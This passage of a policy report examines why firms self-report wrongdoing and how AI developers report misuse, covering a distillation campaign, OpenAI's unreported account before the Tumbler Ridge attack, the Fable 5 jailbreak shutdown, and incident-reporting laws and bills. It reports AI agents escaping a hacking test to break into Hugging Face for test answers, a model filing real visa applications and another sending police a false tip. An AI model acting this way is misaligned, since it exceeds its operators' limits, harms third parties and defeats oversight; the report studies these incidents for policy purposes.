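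His comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. It contained only companies that had been caught, and those tend to be companies that regulators visit. Inspections could therefore increase both confessions and discoveries, and his comparison would show no difference. Short and Toffel asked whether an inspected facility is more likely to disclose, which is closer to what an agency wants to know. But an earlier paper by Stretesky and Gabriel also used companies caught by regulators as its comparison, and it found more disclosure of air-pollution violations in industries and regions with many inspections. The choice of comparison group therefore doesn't explain all of the disagreement, but on balance the evidence favours the view that inspections increase disclosure.

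Kaplow and Shavell showed that self-reporting can save an agency inspections, but Short and Toffel found that regulators had to spend substantial enforcement resources to get firms to report, which weakens this advantage.

Stretesky also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that disclosures mostly concerned reporting rules rather than emissions or permits. This fits the pattern of minor disclosures in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, where Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that firms don't disclose significant violations because the policy offers them a bad deal.

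### Whether reporters behave better afterwards

An agency that trusts firms that self-report can shift inspections to other firms. The EPA never promised to do this, and officially it continues to inspect firms that report. Toffel and Short tested whether it still inspected those firms less, and whether they deserved it.

A 2007 paper on Clean Air Act enforcement found that regulators inspected facilities less after a disclosure, especially those with good records. This "inspection holiday", as the paper calls it, can be worth more than the discount on penalties, because inspections take up staff time and may turn up other violations. The facilities' compliance records also improved.

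That improvement is hard to interpret on its own, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often and may cite a firm less once they have come to like it. Toffel and Short's 2008 version therefore adds a better measure, the number of abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which doesn't depend on how an inspector feels about a facility. These events also declined after facilities disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves.

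But there was strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records. Facilities with a history of problems showed no such improvement. A self-report from a firm with a bad record is therefore poor evidence that it has changed, and an agency would be mistaken to inspect it less in response.

The published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), draws the broader conclusion that firms which disclosed and committed to self-policing improved, and that the lighter enforcement they received was warranted. It's less clear that disclosure caused the improvement. A plant whose new manager takes the law seriously might both report old violations and prevent new ones. The report is a useful signal for an agency deciding whom to inspect either way, but a government hoping that a reporting rule will make firms more careful needs to know whether disclosure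 causes improvement.

### Cartels and laboratory experiments

Price-fixing cases are a test of whether a much larger reward leads more firms to report. In 1993 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division began guaranteeing that the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started would escape criminal prosecution. The economist Nathan Miller studied twenty years of the division's cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009).

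Miller could infer something about undiscovered cartels from the number of discoveries over time. Suppose that each year 20 cartels form and the authorities catch 20% of the existing ones. The number of cartels settles at 100, with 20 discoveries a year. If leniency only makes cartels easier to catch, discoveries jump and then drift back to 20, because the authorities can't keep catching more cartels than form. If leniency also deters new cartels, discoveries jump and then fall below 20.

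Miller found the second pattern. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut new cartel formation by 59%. In the example, discoveries would rise to about 32, then eventually fall to about 8.

This is the strongest evidence that a reward for confession can work, although leniency may not explain the whole effect, because Congress had also raised the maximum corporate fine for price-fixing tenfold in 1990. The same method would help interpret the BIS figures. One year of extra disclosures can't distinguish more reporting from more violations, but a jump followed by a lasting fall would suggest that firms had started breaking the rules less. Detecting that pattern would take several years of consistent counts.

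Each cartel member knows that another could confess first and take the only full reward, so a leniency programme raises the probability of detection as well as the discount for confessing. Most prohibited sales lack this pressure. A manufacturer deceived by a front company usually has no partner who might report first, though a distributor who knew about the scheme could do so.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these complications by having people play the role of firms and changing one rule at a time. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and colleagues let participants form cartels and report them. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but it made the surviving cartels more stable. When the experimenters paid participants to report, they reported cartels systematically and prices fell. An agency could hardly offer such rewards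 for prohibited sales, because a seller could make a sale and then collect the reward for reporting it.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested inspection rules instead of self-reporting. Their participants ran firms that were inspected either frequently or rarely, and a frequently inspected firm that was found compliant had a chance of moving to the rarely inspected group. The researchers varied that chance from 10% to 90%. Violations became more common when compliance cost more and when the chance of moving was lower, as the theory predicts.

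But participants only shifted gradually towards the more profitable choice, whereas the theory predicts that everyone complies on one side of a threshold and nobody does on the other. The same probably applies to the earlier reporting thresholds. If reporting pays above a 60% chance of detection, some firms at 50% will report anyway and some at 70% will keep quiet. A modest change in the discount should therefore bring in a few more reports, although the calculation implies either a sudden rush or no response at all.

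### Which drivers matter most

The risk of detection is the best-supported influence on reporting. It has the most studies behind it, and the effect appears for inspections, penalties and targeted warnings. Recently inspected firms are also more likely to file pollution reports that the law already requires. The effect should carry over to any field where an agency can credibly threaten to investigate. For exporters, the closest equivalent to the steel-mill letter is BIS's "red flag" letter, though any extra voluntary reports would probably have to concern customers that the letter doesn't name. Diverted chips are also harder to find than factories, because they could be almost anywhere, whereas the EPA knows where the factories are.

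Pfarrer and colleagues found, however, that formal regulatory sanctions made firms less likely to voluntarily correct their past earnings. They studied more than 2,500 listed firms over eight years, 170 of which made such corrections. Perhaps managers who see a penalty realize how expensive an admission would be, especially one that investors will read. If so, enforcement encourages confidential reports more reliably than public ones.

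The second factor is the size of the penalty discount, though the good evidence concerns very large discounts. Full immunity increased self-reporting by cartel members, and *Turning Themselves In* gives some evidence that state immunity laws increased environmental disclosures. The Justice Department's more generous terms for bribery cases have not visibly increased declinations, but any effect would be hard to isolate because the terms changed several times while enforcement rose and fell. None of this evidence applies to firms that face no penalty.

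Penalizing firms for staying silent probably makes them report more, but the evidence is weaker. Serious disclosures to BIS increased, but too many other things could explain the increase. Companies incorporated in states with breach-notification rules hid a smaller share of the attacks on them, but that comparison depends on a doubtful assumption about which companies each law covered. Still, a penalty for silence is the driver most likely to work on firms that have done nothing else wrong, because it makes silence itself a violation. Its effect depends on the chance of detection, since a firm that expects nobody to find out has little reason to fear a fine. Similarly, a legal duty did not get every firm to file pollution reports, and inspections helped.

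Legal protection has the weakest record of increasing self-reporting, though more for lack of evidence than because it has failed. *Turning Themselves In* found no evidence that state laws keeping environmental audits out of court increased disclosure. But those laws protected a firm's audit documents, and the firm could still be penalized for the violations they described. A use restriction like CIRCIA's covers the report itself, and nobody has measured its effect.

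Habit and social pressure are the hardest factors to rank. Pfarrer and colleagues found that firms were more likely to correct their earnings when other firms in their industry put informal pressure on them. Berglas, a former agent, gives a similar account of hospitals and utilities learning to call the FBI, which encourages companies to meet its local agents before anything goes wrong. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one study of accounting and one former agent's impression. The effect seems most likely to carry over to industries with a few prominent firms that watch each other closely.

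Firms are also more likely to report when the person deciding has nobody to protect. In August 2008 the EPA offered extra incentives to companies that audited facilities they had recently bought, partly to reverse the fall in disclosures. A new owner can report the previous owner's violations without exposing its own managers, so it doesn't face the conflict of interest that kept the sales director in the earlier example quiet.

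## What AI developers report about misuse today

An AI developer that reports misuse of its model is much like a company that reports a previous owner's pollution, because the wrongdoing was mostly somebody else's. Developers describe some misuse in public, on their own schedule, and report some privately to governments, police and each other. The law requires them to report only a small part of it.

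### What a developer can see

Most people use AI models over the internet, so their requests pass through computers run by the developer or by a cloud company that sells access to the model. Each request comes from an account, which often has a payment method attached, and from a network address that can suggest the user's location. The developer can scan requests and compare accounts, which lets it monitor its product in use, unlike a chipmaker, which sees its customer only at the time of sale.

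Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, doesn't sell access to them in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for what it calls national security reasons. In February 2026, it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI companies had gained access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

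| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

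The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. A keen programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so an investigator looking at one account at a time might have noticed nothing odd. The pattern was visible only across accounts, where variations of the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, appeared tens of thousands of times.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and followed it until MiniMax launched its model. Anthropic didn't say whether it left accounts open to watch them, as investigators sometimes do with a prohibited buyer, or whether new accounts kept replacing the ones it closed.

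Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying data. Anthropic also had reasons to publish, since it competes with the three companies and used the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. None of this makes the account wrong, but those reasons help explain why the case became public in such detail.

### What a developer can't see

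The Chinese companies bought access from resellers, which ran networks of accounts on Anthropic's service and on cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The resellers hid the real customer, as front companies do when they buy chips. Anthropic could see the traffic but needed other evidence to work out who was behind it, some of which came from companies that had noticed the same actors on their own platforms.

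A developer can't search records it hasn't kept. Many business customers want an AI company to delete their data immediately, often to protect trade secrets or their own clients. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it required 30 days of data storage so that it could investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

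Open-weight models are the largest gap in this reporting. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer has no account to close or log to search. If companies such as Anthropic get better at catching misuse, some users will presumably move to open-weight models, and published reports could then show misuse falling when it hasn't.

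### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, listed what the main developers had published by late 2025.

| Company | Publications on misuse |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports on misuse cases in March and August 2025, and running counts of banned accounts, appeals, reports of child abuse material and police requests |
| OpenAI | Eight reports between February 2024 and October 2025, on state-linked hackers, covert influence campaigns and other abuse |
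| Google | A January 2025 study of how scammers and state-backed groups had tried to misuse its Gemini model |
| Meta | Quarterly reports on abuse of its social platforms, but none on its AI models |

Microsoft, which sells access to other developers' models as well as its own, reports misuse mainly through its security business. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described how hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models. In December 2024, it sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to generate harmful images with Microsoft's AI service. A lawsuit is an unusual way to disclose misuse, but it let Microsoft ask a court for permission to seize the group's website.

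These reports are often detailed. In its reports, OpenAI names groups, counts the accounts it closed and describes what the groups were trying to do, such as writing malware or running fake political campaigns. Defenders at other companies can learn a good deal from these details.

AI developers' misuse reports can't be used to measure how much misuse there is. Each company chooses which cases to write up, and it has the same reasons as a security firm to write about sophisticated foreign hackers it caught rather than ordinary fraud it missed. Even a full count of banned accounts wouldn't give the number of misusers, because one reseller can hold thousands of accounts and a banned user can open a new one.

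The reports also don't show how often a company tells the police. Anthropic's counts include requests from police, which differ from information the company volunteers. To estimate a disclosure rate, an outsider would need the number of serious cases staff considered referring and the number they referred. OpenAI's handling of one such case became public only because the user later killed people.

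The institute also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of ability without adequate safeguards. Both commitments concern what a model can do, so neither requires the company to report a user.

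### What they share privately

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information under a signed agreement. It covers flaws that could defeat safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it probably does not cover an ordinary fraudster. The companies have not made public how often they use it.

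Anthropic sent technical indicators from the distillation case to other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", which it didn't name. In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers pass information on software vulnerabilities to providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This information can help a power company fix its network, but the group isn't meant to identify which user attacked it.

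Developers report individual users mostly to the police or to bodies that work with the police. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. Because the law covers one kind of material and names one recipient, staff don't have to debate each case. For other crimes, American developers generally write their own rules about when to call the police.

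### The account OpenAI didn't report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its monitoring flagged violent content. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to tell Canadian police. OpenAI's rule was to contact police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and its managers decided the account didn't meet that test. The company contacted the police after the attack.

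Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the company announced changes before the end of the month. It no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time before it considers a referral. It brought in mental health and behaviour specialists to help judge hard cases, and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI said it would have referred the original account under the new rules.

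A lower threshold for referring users to the police also has drawbacks. Suppose one in 1,000 users banned for violent content will attack somebody. Referring them all would give the police one real threat and 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help. Nobody has published the real ratio. OpenAI must know roughly how many accounts it bans for violence, but it would learn which users were dangerous only if they attacked someone. Referring more users may also lead some people to stop confiding in the product.

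In June 2025 OpenAI had more reason to keep quiet than to report. A referral would have taken staff time and might have angered an innocent user, while silence would hurt the company only if the user went on to commit violence. In that case the silence would very likely be exposed, because police would investigate the attacker and OpenAI's records would show that its staff had noticed.

A developer that never scanned its users' conversations would have had no decision to defend. This is the problem Arlen describes, in which a firm's monitoring produces evidence against it, and here it arises without any fine. Rewarding developers that monitor, or penalizing those that don't, would reduce the problem, while blaming only those that monitored and judged wrongly makes it worse.

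### The jailbreak that took two models offline

In June 2026, Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get Anthropic's Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold, and Amazon reported this to the government. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 to the general public with strict safeguards, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for selected users. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

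Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the government's request or on its own initiative. Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

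The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence the government had.

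Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that exploiting the weakness amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. A spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

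Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks investigating. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, which draws on Anthropic's own announcement, reports that many less capable models could spot the flaws Fable 5 had found, and that every model they tested could reproduce the one working exploit. This supports Anthropic on the technical point, but it doesn't settle whether Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic eventually built a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

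The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In return for the closer relationship it said it wanted with the government, Anthropic committed to quickly sharing newly discovered jailbreaks and patterns of abuse, giving officials early access to models with new security-related abilities, and devoting staff and computing power to joint research. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

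The promise to share abuse patterns is the closest thing in the United States to an agreement that a developer will report misuse in general. Anthropic announced no deadline, no definition of an abuse pattern, and no penalty for breaking the promise. But it made the promise just after the government had taken its best product off the market, which may give it a stronger reason to comply than a fine would.

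Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Suppose a shutdown of this length would cost a developer $500 million. If reporting a jailbreak had a 2% chance of causing one, the expected cost would be $10 million, equal to the fine in the earlier worked examples. A developer that stays silent also risks a shutdown, because another company may report the flaw, as Amazon did.

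Whether a developer reports a flaw depends on which account of the calls it believes. If Sacks is right, a company has little to fear from reporting a flaw and fixing it promptly, because the government was responding to a refusal. If Anthropic is right, officials may shut down a model over a minor weakness with almost no notice, so a developer has reason to hesitate before reporting one.

### What the law requires

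California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents". The three definitions are identical, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They cover four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage
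- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Most misuse fits none of these kinds of event. A fraudster who uses a model to empty pensioners' bank accounts hasn't stolen the weights, and his victims' losses will be far below $1 billion. The fourth kind requires no harm, but it covers only deception by the model, so a user who lies to the developer doesn't count.

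California's law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Arnold and Llerena note that even when developers must report, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

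The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, including any that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply sets a deadline of two to 15 days, depending on severity. It also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

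The word "indirectly" in the EU rule probably covers some misuse, such as a poisoning by someone who learned the method from a model. But the harm must already have happened, so the rule would not require a developer to report a user who is still planning an attack.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI come closest to a duty to report prohibited users. They require companies to remove unlawful content and report user misuse to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a system for controlling information, with no direct connection to catastrophic risk. Because China forbids much political speech, the duty also makes developers inform on their users' opinions. Democracies that want a similar duty have to define misuse narrowly enough to avoid that.

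The table shows how the American and European rules would have applied to the three cases above if all the rules had been in force at the time. The last column covers a White House demand from October 2026.

| Event | State laws | EU rules | White House demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 fraudulent accounts | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Tumbler Ridge account, before the attack | No | No | Unclear |
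| Tumbler Ridge account, after the attack | No, because the toll was below the threshold | Possibly, for a similar attack in Europe, if the model contributed | Unclear |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | No | No, because it caused no known harm | Probably |

### The White House's demand

The demand followed a control incident, which is not a form of misuse. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. (An agent is an AI system that can act by itself, for example by using websites or running programs.) The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks, in which a person tries to make the model misbehave.

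In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's public website. The practice form it was supposed to fill in had failed to load (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and reported them to the government in early October.

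The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded on 9 October by telling the whole industry that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text. The statement does not define an incident, set a deadline beyond "immediately", specify a penalty or cite a law that would make the demand binding.

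Even a strictly enforced demand for disclosure would affect only part of the delay, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. The model sent the false tip in July and Anthropic told the police in early October, but most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip in late September. The same limit applies to misuse, particularly when it comes through a reseller.

The missing penalty matters less because the government has other power over the industry. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is vice-chair of the task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. After June, no developer could dismiss that as an empty threat. But the threat has no stated trigger, so companies can't tell from it which events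 to report. A cautious company might report everything, while another might report only what it thinks officials will discover.

The task force has since done more to build a reporting system than to explain its demand. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it put Michael in charge of a channel for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but discussed no new laws or rules. If the channel covers jailbreaks, it will be the first federal one aimed partly at misuse. The federal guidance on control incidents came out the next day, and one of its ten voluntary practices is notifying the government.

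In November Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers' incident reports, and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the six companies that had signed a non-binding safety accord. They are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six, though both sell access to other developers' models and so see customers whom those developers may not see.

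A White House memo of 7 December moved from threatening companies towards protecting them. It gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. It also asks the agencies to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, adds that companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

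The memo can restrain federal agencies, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. It also concerns cyber threats, so it would give little protection to a developer that wanted to report a fraudster or a violent user. Congress could go further, for example by passing the AI Incident Reporting Act.

### How officials have answered reports of control incidents

Developers have themselves reported several control incidents, in which, unlike misuse, no user asked for the harm. The reactions give other companies an idea of what to expect. Officials might treat a misuse report more gently, because in a control incident the developer has nobody else to blame.

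The first major case became public on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena doubt that any state law required OpenAI to disclose this, mainly because the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

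Members of Congress responded by proposing more control. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, backed a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a developer loses control of a model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). Meta then became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August. In September, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration's new framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that unreleased models cause.

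Reuters found that developers had often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Slow detection, as in Philadelphia, may explain some of the delay, but a company that discloses a problem only after an outsider has found it looks much like the listed companies that withheld news of cyberattacks.

The European Commission may be the first authority to take formal action. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it plans to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or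 €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Hoefer adds that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps someone trying to prevent the next incident. If the Commission fines either company, other developers will care less about the size of the fine than about whether coming forward reduced it.

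## Writing a reporting rule for misuse of AI models

A promise of leniency can't persuade an AI developer to report a customer's misuse, because the developer usually owes no fine. Even full immunity, which persuaded price-fixers to come forward, would leave the developer no better off than if it had kept quiet. A government that wants these reports has to require them and penalize developers that don't file them.

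The drafter must decide which misuse developers have to report and what they must know before the duty applies. The drafter must also decide who receives reports, when they are due, what limits to place on how officials use them, how to penalize developers that fail to report, and what developers get in return for reporting.

A bill before Congress covers most of these points. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, two weeks after the directive that took Fable 5 offline. He described it as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers, according to a Reuters report relayed by the business news site PYMNTS. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and only those developers would have to report.

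The bill has hardly moved. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor, no amendments and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In late August PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still gave its status as introduced. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill with sponsors from both parties, was in the same committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 2 December Arnold and Amdur (2026) were still urging Congress to act in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*. Bills lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Moran's text will probably matter most as a draft for the next Congress.

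### Which misuse to report

The simplest rule would require a report only after someone is hurt. Harm is easy to recognise and rare enough that the reports wouldn't overwhelm the people reading them. But under this rule, OpenAI would have had nothing to report about the Tumbler Ridge attacker until eight people were dead. Arnold and Llerena also object that when only mass harm triggers a report, the government learns little that it wouldn't have learned anyway.

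A rule could instead require a report whenever a developer identifies a prohibited user. Staff would then not have to guess what the user intends, but it is hard to decide whose prohibitions should count. If every breach of the developer's own terms counted, the developer would have to report a 12-year-old who lied about her age, and could shrink its duty by rewriting its terms. A rule limited to legal prohibitions could miss the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found, because Anthropic's own policy barred the three Chinese companies. A workable compromise would cover organisations on a government list, foreign military and intelligence services, and networks of accounts that hide who controls them.

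Bypassed safeguards are a third possible trigger. People jailbreak models constantly, often to get fairly harmless content, so the rule would have to cover only jailbreaks that reliably unlock help with serious attacks. The rest seem better suited to the voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems that another bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would have the standards agency NIST run.

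The widest option adds near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Kara notes that the public learned of the recent breakouts from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold.

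The AI industry wants a narrower rule. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad definitions would bury the serious cases, and recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they would probably say this even if it weren't true. But their concern about volume is justified up to a point. If developers filed 50,000 reports a year and an analyst could read ten a day, the agency would need about 23 analysts just to read them. At 500 reports a year, one analyst could finish in under three months and spend the rest of the year investigating.

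Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, and failed safeguards. Regulators could drop a category once everyone understood it. This works well for jailbreaks but less well for prohibited users. A report on the tenth front company working for the same army wouldn't change the government's understanding of the risks, but the government would still want the company's name, so a rule about prohibited users has to cover such cases too.

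The closest existing proposal comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It listed detected misuse, such as disinformation campaigns and biological weapons development, among the incidents that the UK government should learn about through a reporting process rather than from the news. In both cases, the developer would report the use it had detected, whether or not the user had succeeded.

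### How far Moran's bill reaches

The bill lists seven kinds of reportable activity:

- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards or resist shutdown
- someone gets at a model's weights, or makes an attempt with a credible chance of success
- a model has abilities that could materially help serious cyberattacks
- a model shows, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security
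- a model has abilities that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- one of these things nearly happened, and only luck prevented it
- anything else that Commerce adds by regulation because it relates to serious harm.

Almost everything on the list describes the model, not the person using it. The phrase about getting around safeguards refers to a model that does this itself, so it doesn't cover a user's jailbreak. The *FRONTIER Act* is narrower, with four triggers: access to weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer. The table applies both bills to events from this report and to two hypothetical events.

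| Event | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Possibly, if it revealed a serious hacking ability | No |
| 24,000 accounts collecting Claude's answers | Probably not | No |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker's account | No | No |
| A sanctioned army plans its supplies with an ordinary subscription | No | No |

Moran's bill probably doesn't cover the fraudulent accounts because it defines weights as a model's internal contents, and the Chinese companies collected only the model's answers.

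The clause on near misses comes closest to covering users, since one of its examples of luck is a user who lacked the skill or intent to do harm. But it applies only if the developer's safeguards had nothing to do with the outcome. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent, and a filter blocks the answer and the developer closes the account, the developer has no near miss to report. The person can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. A government trying to find prohibited users would benefit most from reports on the ones that developers catch.

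Two other provisions could help. Once something else triggers a report, the developer must name any known or suspected "threat actor". And because the last item on the list is open-ended, Commerce could add prohibited users by regulation if it could tie them to serious harm, though it isn't required to.

### What a developer has to know

Under Moran's bill, the duty begins when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, so a developer that doesn't look for such events has no duty to report them. If monitoring would turn up ten reportable events a year and each report costs $1 million, a developer that monitors spends $10 million a year more on reporting than a competitor that doesn't. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that attach reporting to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, because a company can then skip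 the assessment or do it badly.

Export-control law covers what a firm had reason to know, as well as what it knew. An equivalent rule for AI developers would list minimum checks and require developers to report anything those checks would have revealed. The rule would also have to require records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation should follow a report. GovAI recommends listing the data that developers must preserve, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also calls for logging standards.

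Users would lose some privacy under such a rule. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their violent fantasies, and a duty to check for misuse could end up requiring firms to read those conversations. American law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring services to report what they find without requiring them to search, but that brings back the incentive not to look.

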